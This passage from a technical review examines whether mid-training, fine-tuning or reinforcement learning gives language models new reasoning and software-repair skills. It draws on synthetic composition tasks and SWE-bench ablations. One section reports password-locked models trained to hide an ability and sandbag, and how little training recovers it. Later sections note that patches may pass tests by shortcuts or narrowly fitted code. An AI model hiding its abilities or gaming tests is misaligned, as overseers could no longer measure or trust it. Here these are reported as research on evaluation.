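The M1 models with 300 mixed examples were trained on G only as part of longer problems. They failed nearly every isolated test of G, yet RL raised their pass@1 to between 17% and 40%. A developer who relied on tests of the separate skills would have rejected these models.

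### From pairs of functions to longer chains

Yuan and colleagues found that RL can teach a model to combine f and g, which appears to contradict the two Qwen results. They used 25 string functions, such as removing vowels or sorting letters, and gave them meaningless names such as `func_16`. They first had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt single-function problems with the definitions in the prompt. They then kept its correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these examples, so it had to memorise what each function did. Finally, they used RL to train it on nested pairs such as `func_2(func_16(x))` and tested it on functions that had not appeared in those pairs.

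RL on pairs of functions raised accuracy on three-function problems from 5% to about 30%, and on four-function problems from 1% to 15%. After RL on single functions, accuracy reached about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on longer problems. This agrees with *OMEGA*, where RL on separate maths skills rarely helped models combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practice on the separate skills helped much less with the combinations.

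The Llama model's starting ability explains most of the conflict with Qu. Before RL, the model could already solve many pairs given enough attempts, so RL had successes to reward. The gains on longer chains were more surprising. On five-function problems, the RL model's lead over its starting point grew from 4 percentage points at pass@1 to about 25 at pass@1024, whereas in Yue and colleagues' maths experiments the gap closed as the number of attempts rose. The string experiment is therefore good evidence that RL can extend what a model can do within a feasible number of attempts.

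Rejection fine-tuning, in which a model attempts problems and then trains only on its own correct answers, did not have the same effect. Trained on the same pairs, it reached 15% on pairs and never more than 2.6% on three-function problems, while RL reached 64% and 27%. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), who worked with chains of symbol-rewriting rules, also found that rejection fine-tuning improved early and then levelled off, while RL went on to solve problems the pretrained model rarely solved. This may be because RL also makes failed attempts less likely. These results don't count against mid-training or supervised fine-tuning on solutions from people or stronger models, because those solutions can contain steps the model would never have tried.

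It is less clear that the Llama model learned a new skill. Before RL, it ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers to three-function problems and dealt with just one function. It had probably learned what nested calls mean from pretraining on code, and the fine-tuning on single-function problems may have taught it to stop after one. RL removed this error, and most of the remaining mistakes were in carrying out individual functions. A supporter of the elicitation view could reasonably argue that RL restored an ability the model already had.

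The same doubt applies to the transfer result. In the Countdown puzzle, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL on the string task raised accuracy on three-number Countdown problems from about 17% to 35%, but only for a model that had already learned basic Countdown. A general habit of working through every part of a problem would transfer this way whether RL created the habit or revived it.

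The task also has a small flaw that makes some chains easier than their length suggests. Two of the functions do the same thing under different names, and another deletes non-letters, which leaves an ordinary word unchanged. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) dropped functions like these when it reused the task. The flaw can't explain RL's lead over rejection fine-tuning, because both methods were evaluated on the same test.

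*Select and Improve* found no new strategies after RL. It used 2,048 examples to train Qwen2.5-1.5B to do arithmetic with scrambled number symbols. One version was trained on solutions that worked forwards from the starting value, another on solutions that worked backwards from the result, and a third on both. All three scored about 80% on short problems. After RL on longer problems, the forwards version levelled off at about 60% and the backwards version at about 50%, while the version trained on both reached at least 95% by learning which strategy suited which problem. This difference came from the strategies in the earlier examples and did not show in the scores before RL.

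### The edge of competence

The Qwen, Gemma and Llama models had all been through ordinary pretraining, so the experimenters knew only part of what the models had learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed that uncertainty by training 100-million-parameter models from scratch on computer-generated word problems about things like animals in zoos or schools in cities. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and a solution counts as correct only if every intermediate quantity is right.

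Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The pretrained model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, and almost never solved those with 15 to 20. The team then ran RL separately on several ranges of difficulty. On problems within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 on all problems beyond the pretraining range, by up to 42 percentage points. When the training problems were much easier or much harder than those with 11 to 14 operations, the reward stopped rising and the model learned little.

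Zhang and colleagues call the range of difficulty where RL is productive the model's "edge of competence". They argue that the two sides of the RL debate have studied tasks of different difficulty. Their experiment supports this, since one pretrained model produced both patterns.

Another experiment varied the share of school problems in the pretraining data. The models saw zoo problems of every difficulty, but the school problems took only two operations and made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. RL then trained the models equally on both settings. The models with 0% or 0.1% didn't learn to solve harder school problems, while those with 1% learned to solve even ones that took 20 operations. RL could extend a skill to a new setting only if the model already had some basic familiarity with that setting.

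How much RL adds also depends on how much the model still has to learn after pretraining. When 20% of the pretraining problems came from the upper end of the 2-to-10 range, RL added more than 22 percentage points to pass@128 on the hardest problems. With more difficult problems in pretraining, the final model was better but the gain from RL was smaller. A small gain from RL may therefore mean only that earlier training had already taught the skill.

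### Dividing the work between mid-training and RL

Zhang and colleagues next asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and RL. Mid-training used worked solutions, mostly with 11 to 14 operations, and RL used the same mix of problems. To compare costs, they converted RL into an equivalent number of training tokens:

$$T_{\text{RL}} \approx \frac{5}{3}\, N r L$$

Here $N$ is the number of RL problems, $r$ is the number of attempts at each problem (six) and $L$ is the maximum length of each attempt (2,048 tokens). The factor of 5/3 accounts for the extra compute RL needs to generate each attempt and check it against a reference copy of the model before learning from it. One RL problem therefore takes as much compute as 20,480 tokens of mid-training.

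Mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, those with 15 to 20 operations. Using 20% of the budget for RL and the rest for mid-training gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but using 80% for RL worked better on the hardest problems.

The headline advantage of mid-training doesn't hold in every setting. With budgets equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more, RL alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, although a mixture of mid-training and RL still had the best pass@1. The main comparison also doesn't quite match compute, since it sets one billion tokens of mid-training against 100 steps of RL, which the formula counts as 2.1 billion tokens. If anything, this mismatch favours RL alone, so it doesn't weaken the case for adding mid-training. Mid-training also helped outside synthetic tasks. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated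 Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports an average pass@64 of 48.1% on a set of ordinary maths benchmarks when mid-training preceded RL, against 44.2% for RL alone.

The training stages don't have to be separate. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model on reasoning puzzles. The mid-training data demonstrated the basic reasoning steps, and RL required the model to combine them in new ways. The researchers compared the usual sequence of stages with recipes that mixed the mid-training data into the last part of pretraining and into RL.

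After RL, the best mixed recipe was more accurate than the best staged one, even on puzzles larger than any in the mid-training or RL data. Before RL, the staged model was ahead on puzzles of ordinary size, so a developer choosing at that point would have picked the recipe that ended up less accurate. Staged training was still more accurate at intermediate computing budgets. Song and colleagues tried about 25 mixed recipes and six staged ones, with only two RL runs of each, so comparing the best of each group gives mixing some advantage.

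If a model continues to train on mid-training data during RL, an experimenter can't cleanly attribute the ability to one stage. The experimenter can still find out which data the model needed by leaving some of them out.

### Abilities that are known to be hidden

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) started with a model that had an ability and trained it to hide that ability, whereas the experiments described so far started with a model that lacked one or seemed to. They trained the model to imitate a much weaker one whenever a password was missing, introducing the kind of password-locked model that Hofstätter and colleagues later used. Because the ability was certainly there, the experiment measured how much training it takes to bring it out without knowing the password.

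Training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, including short programming problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Unlocking the model on one kind of problem often unlocked it on others too.

RL without any examples also recovered most of the hidden ability in programming, but it did worse in maths. The locked model rarely produced a correct maths solution because it was imitating a model that was poor at maths, so RL had too little to reward. RL had the same problem with Qu's M2 models, but they had never learned to combine the operations, whereas the locked model could already do the maths. We therefore can't tell from RL's failure whether an ability is missing or hidden.

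The team had locked the models with light fine-tuning, which may be easy to undo. In a smaller experiment, they trained models with the lock in place from the beginning. These models needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though this was still a small amount.

A large jump from a single example is strong evidence of elicitation, but needing thousands of examples is only weak evidence that the ability was missing before. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to be good at the task before hiding the ability, so it was probably easier to elicit than one a model picked up incidentally from pretraining. The numbers of examples also aren't directly comparable across experiments, since Greenblatt and colleagues trained on each example many times and Qu only once.

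### What carries over to repository repair

The finding most likely to carry over is that the effect of RL depends on whether the model sometimes succeeds on the training tasks. This held for digit strings, word problems and locked programming skills, and it follows from RL's need for some successes to reward. The models' scores before RL poorly predicted its effect, which probably carries over too. The specific thresholds, such as 100 mixed examples or 1% of pretraining data, almost certainly don't carry over.

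The models in these experiments have between 18 million and 8 billion parameters, and larger models may combine skills with less help. Practising combinations still seems to help somewhat larger models, though. In *Composition-RL* (2026), adding pairs of linked maths problems to RL raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. The experiments differ even more from the training of software agents in how much data they use. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens for such agents, a hundred times as many tokens as the mid-training in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison.

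A bigger difference is that nobody has a complete list of the skills a software repair requires, or knows which of them a given model has already practised together. Qu could be sure that M2 had never seen F and G mixed in its task training. A developer can remove the benchmark's projects from the training data, but not every example of someone reading an error message and changing a line of code. Pretraining data contain a lot of Python, so models' exposure to coding skills is probably well above any minimum like the 1% in the school problems. Records of developers at work are scarcer, so adding them in mid-training may help agents more than adding source code would, but the synthetic experiments don't test this.

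On the synthetic tasks, Qu and Zhang and colleagues could also verify every step, so a correct result meant a correct method. On SWE-bench, a patch can pass the tests for the wrong reasons. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct intermediate steps during training, pass@1 on the hardest problems improved by 4–5%, and the models relied less on shortcuts. Nobody has an equally reliable check for the steps of a software repair, so an RL gain on SWE-bench may come partly from shortcuts that a stricter grader would reject.

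The tasks also differ in length, since Qu's problems have at most four operations and a repair can take dozens of turns. Even after RL, each extra function roughly halved the Llama model's accuracy on the string task, so the skill it learned wouldn't extend to chains that long. The structure of a solution also affects its difficulty. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models training on Countdown mastered solutions that split into balanced parts before they mastered long, lopsided ones, and that some lopsided forms stayed unreliable. A repair in which each step depends on the previous result is closer to the lopsided kind.

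Unlike the models in these experiments, an agent can run a test, see that its patch is wrong and try something else, which may make a long task much easier than its number of steps suggests. There is some evidence that RL extends what agents can do in such settings. *KARL* (2026) reports that training document-search agents with RL improved their best result at every number of attempts measured. But the synthetic experiments can't show whether mid-training or RL teaches a model to respond to a failing test, because their models receive no outside information between reading the problem and answering it.

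## Experiments that vary mid-training and measure SWE-bench scores

Researchers can test the effect of mid-training by ablation. They give one copy of a model a mid-training stage but not another, put both through the same post-training, and compare their resolve rates on real repositories. A team usually trains each version only once, so a gain of one or two points may be due to chance.

### Practising the steps before the whole job

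In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a model for a fixed workflow makes it easier to turn into an agent. The team, led from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, started with Qwen2.5-72B-Base, a general model that had only been pretrained, and mid-trained it on about 150 billion tokens.

About 50 billion of those tokens were pull requests rewritten as Agentless exercises, in which the model names the files to change or writes the edit. Another 20 billion were pull requests laid out commit by commit, with each commit message followed by its code. Qwen models wrote the remaining 20 billion, which the team repeated four times. Half of this synthetic text was reasoning about which files to edit, and the other half imitated an agent that could search and open files but not run code. In these imitations, the agent opens a wrong file, remarks that it needs no change,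 and then makes the human developer's commits as if they were its own.

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of quantity by mid-training on 50, 100 and 150 billion tokens and fine-tuning each version on the same 2,000 bug-fixing examples. The share of issues fixed at the first attempt rose with each increase in tokens. They ran this test in the fixed workflow, so the results show that more of the data improved bug fixing, but not whether it improved the model's ability to run an agent loop.

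Their adaptation test does, by comparing four checkpoints: base, mid-trained, fine-tuned and RL. After mid-training, the team had fine-tuned the model on long reasoning from DeepSeek R1 and then applied RL to the editing step. For the test, they trained each checkpoint on different numbers of agent trajectories, from none to all 5,016, taken from SWE-smith, a public collection that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced in the SWE-agent harness.

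The RL checkpoint matched the base model's best score after training on $2^{23}$ tokens (100 trajectories). The base model needed 48 times as many tokens to reach that score, $1.5 \times 2^{28}$ (the whole collection). The mid-trained checkpoint scored lower than the RL checkpoint after zero trajectories or a single training step, but matched it after 200 trajectories.

This is the closest SWE-bench experiment to the tests on password-locked models. A model that becomes a good agent after training on 200 trajectories probably had most of the skill already, while one that is still behind after 5,016 probably lacked some of it. By that standard, mid-training supplied much of what the base model was missing, and the later stages mainly reduced the number of trajectories needed by a couple of hundred.

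The result has weaknesses, though. The fine-tuned checkpoint's score dropped sharply at 200 trajectories, which suggests that single points on these curves are unreliable. Counting repeats, the simulated agent sessions made up about 40 billion of the 150 billion mid-training tokens, so the model had already trained on something close to the agent loop. The 48-fold saving doesn't account for mid-training.

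Yang and colleagues also looked at where in a run the extra successes came from. After fine-tuning on all 5,016 trajectories, they gave each agent three attempts at the 500 Verified tasks and had another model, Kimi K2, mark where the agent first finished its fix.

| Starting checkpoint | Correct at first fix | Correct at the end | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 484 | 578 | 1,500 |
| RL | 605 | 718 | 1,500 |

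Of the 140 additional successes, 121 were already present at the first fix, before the agent had any test results on its patch. The agent from the RL checkpoint also turned a net 13% of bad fixes into correct ones, compared with 9% for the agent from the base model. The large share of successes at the first fix fits better with gains in finding and fixing bugs than with gains in responding to feedback, which *daVinci-Dev* treats as central. The first fix separates these skills only roughly, however, because the agent has to search the project and reproduce the error before it writes that fix.

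*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) provides a smaller check on whether workflow practice transfers. SFT on agent data alone gave 48.9% on Verified, and adding Agentless examples gave 49.9%. The gain is in the same direction as Yang and colleagues found, but one point is too small to add much support.

### Pull requests written out as work

*daVinci-Dev* argues against practising the steps separately and keeps each pull request together in one document. One example comes from Waitress, a Python web server that was wrongly stripping characters from the ends of header values. The document gives the issue, the developer's description of the change, the relevant file and a short summary by a language model. It ends with an edit that deletes the line `value = value.strip()`, in the search-and-replace form that many harnesses use.

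The team identified the relevant files from the finished change, so the document has none of the false starts of a real agent run. It also contains no test output. A model can learn from it which file an issue concerns and what the edit looks like, but not what to do after opening the wrong file.

The collection has a Python part of 41.9 billion tokens, which covers small changes from about 740,000 projects, and a general part of 26.7 billion tokens, which covers many languages and includes reviewers' comments. To supply the missing feedback, the team ran GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in SWE-agent on tasks with working tests. This produced 18,500 successful trajectories and 55,500 failed ones, totaling 3.1 billion tokens. The mid-training mix included both, with the successful ones repeated three times.

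The team then compared weak fine-tuning, on 0.11 billion tokens of SWE-smith trajectories, with strong fine-tuning, on 0.7 billion tokens of successful trajectories from GLM-4.6. The table gives resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified for Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, averaged over four evaluation runs.

| Mid-training data | Fine-tuning | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Weak | 34.8% | 38.0% |
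| All pull requests | Weak | 39.5% | 46.4% |
| None | Strong | 53.0% | 56.6% |
| Python pull requests | Strong | 52.9% | 56.5% |
| All pull requests | Strong | 54.1% | 58.2% |
| Python pull requests and GLM-4.6 runs | Strong | 53.6% | 57.8% |
| All pull requests and GLM-4.6 runs | Strong | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| GLM-4.6 runs | None | 43.7% | 47.1% |
| Python pull requests and GLM-4.6 runs | None | 49.9% | 54.8% |

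For the 72B model, mid-training on all the pull requests added 8.4 points under weak fine-tuning but only 1.6 under strong fine-tuning. For the 32B model, the gains were 4.7 and 1.1. The Python part, which the team had chosen to suit the benchmark, added nothing under strong fine-tuning at either size.

Kimi-Dev shows the same pattern. After weak fine-tuning, its mid-trained checkpoint scored about 46%, which *daVinci-Dev* estimates from a graph, compared with 38.0% without mid-training. After strong fine-tuning, Kimi-Dev scored 56.2%, no better than the 56.6% of a model without mid-training. The second comparison may be slightly unfair because Moonshot had not released the mid-trained checkpoint. *daVinci-Dev* used the RL checkpoint instead, and RL may have tied that checkpoint too closely to the Agentless format.

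### Whether fine-tuning can replace mid-training

These results may mean that mid-training and fine-tuning partly substitute for each other. If both teach a model to repair software, good fine-tuning leaves less for mid-training to add.

A ceiling may explain some of this pattern, since the easy gains are gone by the time a model reaches 56%, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. In the 72B model, mid-training removed about 14% of the remaining failures with weak fine-tuning and less than 4% with strong fine-tuning. Scores on SWE-bench Verified have also since risen far above 58%, so the tasks left plenty of room for improvement. GLM-4.6 may have set a lower ceiling, because a model that imitates its trajectories may not score much higher than GLM-4.6 did.

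The strong fine-tuning set has more than six times as many tokens as SWE-smith and a different teacher. Its tasks also come from real pull requests, whereas SWE-smith mostly uses artificial bugs, so the strong set overlaps more with the mid-training data. The experiment can't separate the effect of that overlap from the effects of size and teacher. A cleaner test would vary the number of trajectories from one source, as Yang and colleagues did, and measure the benefit of mid-training at each amount.

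*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, from NVIDIA, comes close to that test. NVIDIA mid-trained two of its models, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super, then fine-tuned versions with and without mid-training on either 33 billion or 100 billion tokens of the same data mix. If fine-tuning can replace mid-training, the benefit of mid-training should shrink as fine-tuning gets longer.

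| Model and mid-training tokens | Benchmark | Gain after short fine-tuning | Gain after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning, 100 billion | Verified | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| Lightning, 100 billion | Multilingual | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Super, 280 billion | Verified | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| Super, 280 billion | Multilingual | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| Super, 280 billion | Pro | +0.1 | −2.1 |
| Super, 280 billion | DeepSWE | +6.0 | +4.0 |

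The gain shrank in four of the six comparisons but grew on Verified for both models. Each version is a single training run, and the team warns that differences of one or two points may be noise. The results only partly support substitution, but they show that some benefits of mid-training can survive a lot of fine-tuning, since even the short version used about ten times as many tokens as five passes over the strong *daVinci-Dev* set.

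The content of the mid-training data seems to matter more. The NVIDIA mix was mostly natural material such as pull requests, whole repositories and build logs, with 10% agent trajectories. The team also trained a version of Lightning without the trajectories. After full fine-tuning, the model with no mid-training scored 59.7% on Verified, the version without trajectories scored 60.5%, and the version with them scored 63.5%.

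This agrees quite well with *daVinci-Dev*. In both studies, pull requests and similar material added little once fine-tuning included plenty of good agent examples. The substitution argument therefore looks strongest for pull-request material. More agent trajectories still helped Lightning, possibly because they covered tasks and harnesses that the fine-tuning data did not.

In a longer NVIDIA run, Lightning's Verified score rose little after the first 100 billion tokens of mid-training. It went from 60.7% without mid-training to 64.1% after 100 billion tokens and 64.5% after 500 billion. Over the same run, Lightning's Multilingual score rose from 55.8% to 57.4% and then 62.8%. Judging by Verified alone would therefore understate how much the model improved over the last 400 billion tokens.

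Strong results from fine-tuning alone can also be seen as evidence for elicitation. The 72B Qwen model reached 56.6% with no mid-training on code, after fine-tuning on 18,500 successful trajectories that contained about a hundredth as many tokens as the pull-request data. It had probably already learned much of the necessary skill in general pretraining. But 18,500 worked examples are far more than a prompt or a reminder about format, and they came from GLM-4.6, which could already do the task, so the Qwen model may have learned some of the skill from them.

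### The same agent runs in two stages

*daVinci-Dev* poses a more basic problem for crediting the ability to one stage, because the successful GLM-4.6 trajectories in the strong fine-tuning set are also in the mid-training mix. The best 72B model, which scored 58.5%, was therefore trained on them in both stages.

The models could not work as agents before fine-tuning unless mid-training included those runs. The 72B model scored 47.1% with the runs, and 54.8% when the mix also included the Python pull requests. The pull requests contributed to the higher score, but the model had learned to operate the harness from complete demonstrations, which are the usual training data for SFT.

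The same difficulty affects the learning curve in *daVinci-Dev*, where resolve rates rise steadily during mid-training until the 72B model reaches 54.9%. *SWE-Universe* (2026) also reports rising scores on Verified and Multilingual as a Qwen3-Next model trains on agent trajectories. These curves show that the models improved during a stage called mid-training, but not that they would have improved without agent demonstrations or that the same demonstrations would have worked less well in SFT.

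The *daVinci-Dev* table allows a rough comparison between using GLM-4.6's trajectories in mid-training and using them in fine-tuning. The 72B model scored 47.1% when the trajectories were used only in mid-training, and 56.6% when the successful ones were used only in fine-tuning. In mid-training, the model was trained on the failed trajectories once and the successful ones three times, and it learned to predict everything in the record, including the computer's responses. In fine-tuning, it was trained on only the successful trajectories, five times, and learned to predict only the agent's own actions. Together, these choices made a difference of 9.5 points, which is larger than the gain from pull requests under weak fine-tuning.

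Part of the difference may come from training the model to predict the computer's responses. Lightning later scored 37.8% on SWE-bench Verified when the NVIDIA team trained it on the agent's actions alone, but only 27.5% when they trained it on the responses as well. The responses are often long file listings and test logs, and learning to predict them may take capacity away from learning what to do. But Yang and colleagues included them on purpose, so that the model would learn how an environment reacts.

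The label "mid-training" is a poor guide to what a model has learned. It usually refers to a position in the training sequence, but people often use it to mean a kind of data, such as raw code and pull requests. Size doesn't distinguish the stages either, since the full NVIDIA fine-tuning was larger than the whole *daVinci-Dev* mid-training run. A claim that mid-training supplies agentic ability is easier to test if it specifies the data, which parts of the data the model learns to predict, and the training before and after.

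To separate the effect of the training stage from the effect of the data, an experimenter could put the same trajectories into mid-training in one run and fine-tuning in another, with the same number of passes and the same rule for which tokens count toward the loss. The NVIDIA team kept its mid-training trajectories separate from its fine-tuning data, so the model didn't just see the same examples again in fine-tuning. But the team didn't try moving those trajectories into a longer fine-tuning stage, so the 3-point gain from them could come from the extra data rather than from the stage at which the model saw it.

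Trajectories in mid-training also helped models work in different harnesses. Across six harnesses, Lightning averaged 48.1% on Verified with no mid-training, 49.9% after mid-training without trajectories and 59.8% after mid-training with them. The gain was 3.8 points in OpenHands, the team's default harness, but 19 points in Codex. The mid-training trajectories came from more than ten harnesses, including Codex, so the model had already trained on their tools. Much of the Codex gain may come from familiarity with that harness, since the same model improved far less in OpenHands.

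### Three million trajectories in the wrong format

Meta's Code World Model (CWM) had far more agent data in mid-training than the *daVinci-Dev* models. *CWM* (FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter model trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining and 5 trillion in mid-training. The mid-training data included 3 million trajectories of Llama and Qwen agents working on real issues and on bugs the team had planted. It also included line-by-line records of running Python programs, so that the model could learn how each line changes the program's variables.

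The team wanted the model to learn how a computer responds to an agent's actions, so it kept trajectories in which the agent failed. It also trained the model on about half of the computer's responses. The NVIDIA result suggests that training on these responses may have made the trajectories less useful for learning what to do, but the two projects differ too much in size and method to compare directly.

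The team wanted the finished agent to reason at length between tool calls, a format that the mid-training trajectories did not use. Without examples of that format in SFT, the fine-tuned model resolved hardly any issues because of format errors. The team therefore trained an early checkpoint with RL, collected its best successful trajectories and added them to the SFT data. Over three rounds, the score on Verified after SFT rose to 30%, 37% and then 43%. After a final round of RL, CWM scored 65.8% when it could generate several patches and submit the one it ranked highest.

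The model probably learned useful repair skills from the 3 million trajectories but scored near zero because it couldn't express them in the required format. The rise to 43% doesn't measure those skills, because the new examples came from versions of the model that had already been through RL and could pass on improvements from RL as well as the format.

In preparation for RL, *CWM* identifies about 5,700 training tasks that the fine-tuned model had failed on every attempt, with at least 32 attempts per task. Putting the hidden tests into the prompt raised the success rate on these tasks to about 30%. *CWM* uses this to give RL some successes to learn from. The result also suggests that the model could often write a suitable change when the prompt showed exactly what the tests would check. Some of the original failures may have come from vague issues, and some of the new successes may have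 come from code written narrowly to pass the visible tests.

### Mid-training without agent runs

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether mid-training helps when its data contain no agent trajectories. In *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models*, they hid functions in ordinary Python files and trained models to fill the gaps. They compare a function call to one step of an agent's work. In a function call, the program sends a request, other code does the work, and the program continues with the result. An agent similarly issues a command, receives output it didn't write and decides what to do next.

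To choose which functions to hide, they gave each one a score. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$\text{score} = d \times \frac{C \times I}{C + I}$$

$C$ measures the function's complexity, based on length, branching and nesting. $I$ measures how much one can infer about the function from the rest of the file, for example from the places that call it or a written description. The factor $d$ lowers the score of functions that would be hard to reconstruct even with that information. A function needs both complexity and information elsewhere in the file to score well. For example, a method that adds up a calculator's entries has $C = 0.40$ and $I = 0.48$, which gives a score of about 0.22, well above the cut-off of 0.08.

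Google's Gemini-3-Flash then wrote a short explanation and a replacement for each hidden function without seeing the original, and a second copy of Gemini compared the result with the original. The models were trained on the best 400,000 examples, which totaled 2.6 billion tokens, and then fine-tuned with existing agent recipes.

| Model and agent fine-tuning recipe | No agent training | Fine-tuning only | Mid-training and fine-tuning |
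|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, R2E-Gym | 1.8% | 15.0% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SWE-Smith | 1.8% | 12.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, R2E-Gym | 4.0% | 26.2% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, SWE-Lego | 7.6% | 31.8% | 35.0% |

The gains on Verified range from 2.8 to 5.3 points across all four combinations. Agent fine-tuning by itself added much more, between 10 and 24 points. One would expect this if filling in functions strengthens some of the skills an agent needs but doesn't teach a model to be an agent.

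The smaller gains are uncertain. Wang and colleagues evaluated each finished model three times, which doesn't show how much a second training run would differ. R2E-Gym had reported 19.0% for the 7B model with its recipe alone, higher than the 17.8% that Wang and colleagues reached with mid-training added. A different run of the baseline could therefore remove the whole gain for that combination, though luck is a less likely explanation overall because scores improved repeatedly across models.

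Because Gemini wrote the examples, the models might have improved only by learning from a stronger model. Wang and colleagues tested this on the 7B model with half as many examples. The baseline score was 15.0%. Training without explanations gave 16.1%, training with the 7B model's own explanations gave 16.4%, and training with Gemini's gave 17.0%. Gemini's explanations for randomly chosen functions gave only 15.3%. These results suggest that the choice of functions mattered and that Gemini's reasoning wasn't the only cause of the gain. The evidence is weak, however, because the differences are about as large as the variation between evaluations.

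The 14B model's behaviour gives a better idea of what changed. After mid-training, it made more than twice as many edits in runs where it solved the task, and it finished without submitting a patch far less often. Wang and colleagues also report that it recovered from errors more often, succeeding in 28.8% of the runs that contained an error, up from 24.8%. But about nine in ten runs contained an error, so this figure measures nearly the same thing as the overall resolve rate and isn't separate evidence that the model had learned to handle errors.

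The gain was largest on the 88 tasks whose gold patch changes several functions in one file, where the average success rate rose from 13.6% to 22.7%. It rose by only 2.1 points on single-function tasks, and tasks that involve several files showed no special benefit. This pattern matches the training, which taught models to infer how functions in the same file depend on one another. Some of the overall gain probably comes from greater persistence, since the model had also learned to always write something in the gap.

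Mid-training also reduced the damage that agent fine-tuning did to other coding skills. On LiveCodeBench, a test of self-contained programming problems, the 14B model's score fell from 37.2% to 24.1% after agent fine-tuning alone, but only to 35.2% when mid-training came first. If agent fine-tuning makes a model worse at writing code while teaching it to use a harness, mid-training may improve SWE-bench scores partly by limiting that damage and partly by adding new skills.

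This stage is an unusual example of mid-training because all three models had already been through instruction tuning, which is post-training, before Wang and colleagues trained them to fill in functions. It counts as mid-training only because agent training followed it.

### Lower loss and better reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments measured the effect of mid-training after SFT. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, also measured it after RL. In *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the Cursor Research Team (2026) gave Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B a small, medium or large amount of continued pretraining, mostly on code. Each version then went through a short round of SFT and an identical RL run.

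Just before RL, the team measured each version's loss on Cursor's own code, which is its average error in predicting the next token. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps. This supports the idea that mid-training gives RL more to build on, as Zhang and colleagues found with word problems.

The experiment has only three levels of continued pretraining, though, and it doesn't show whether the gap would last. A model with more continued pretraining may learn faster at first but end up no better after a longer RL run. The reward also comes from Cursor's own tasks, so the size of any effect on SWE-bench is unknown.

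Scores for the production model, Composer 2, don't settle that question. In Cursor's harness it scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, while Kimi K2.5, the model Cursor built it from, scored 65.1%. But Kimi K2.5's developers had reported 73.0% in their own set-up. Much of the 8.6-point improvement may therefore come from training the model in the harness Cursor used to test it. The comparison also combines the effects of continued pretraining and RL.

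The NVIDIA team found loss less useful as a predictor. Prediction error improved with more mid-training, but it didn't track scores after fine-tuning closely enough to guide the choice of recipe. For instance, Lightning's error on held-out code kept falling between 100 and 500 billion tokens of mid-training, while its Verified score barely changed and its Multilingual score rose by more than five points. The team therefore judged recipes with short fine-tuning runs.

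The two findings are compatible. Cursor compared different amounts of the same training, and loss may be a reasonable measure of progress within one recipe. NVIDIA also had to choose between recipes, and a model can get better at predicting code without getting better at deciding which file to open or when to run a test. A developer who picked mid-training data by loss alone could easily undervalue agent trajectories, which made the largest difference to Lightning's scores.

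## Experiments that vary only post-training

Mid-training ablations do not show how far post-training alone can improve a model. To find out, researchers keep the starting model fixed, apply SFT, RL or both, and examine how the model's attempts change.

### Training on the model's own attempts

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct without help from a stronger model. Before this training, Qwen scored 11.4% on SWE-bench Verified, and its main problem was badly formatted commands.

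The team therefore began with rejection fine-tuning. They ran the model ten times on each of 7,249 tasks from SWE-rebench, kept the 6,548 runs that passed the tests (about 9%), and trained the model on them once. They left out any turn whose command caused a formatting error, so the model learned only from valid commands. Its score rose to 20.5%.

RL came next. In each round the model made ten attempts at each of several hundred tasks, or a hundred in the later rounds. An attempt earned 1 if its patch passed the tests and 0 if it didn't, minus a penalty for taking too many steps. The algorithm, a variant of GRPO, compares each reward $R_i$ with the others for the same task:

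$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the mean of the ten rewards and $\sigma_R$ their standard deviation. If two of the ten attempts succeed and no attempt is penalized, each success gets an advantage of +2 and each failure −0.5. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely and everything it wrote in the failures less likely, including commands that did not affect the outcome.

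RL raised the score to 35.7%, and a further stage with longer runs and harder tasks raised it to 39.0%. The team kept SWE-rebench tasks from May and June 2025 out of training. Scores on these also rose, from about 15% to 35% on the May tasks and 32% on the June tasks, so memorised solutions can't explain much of the gain.

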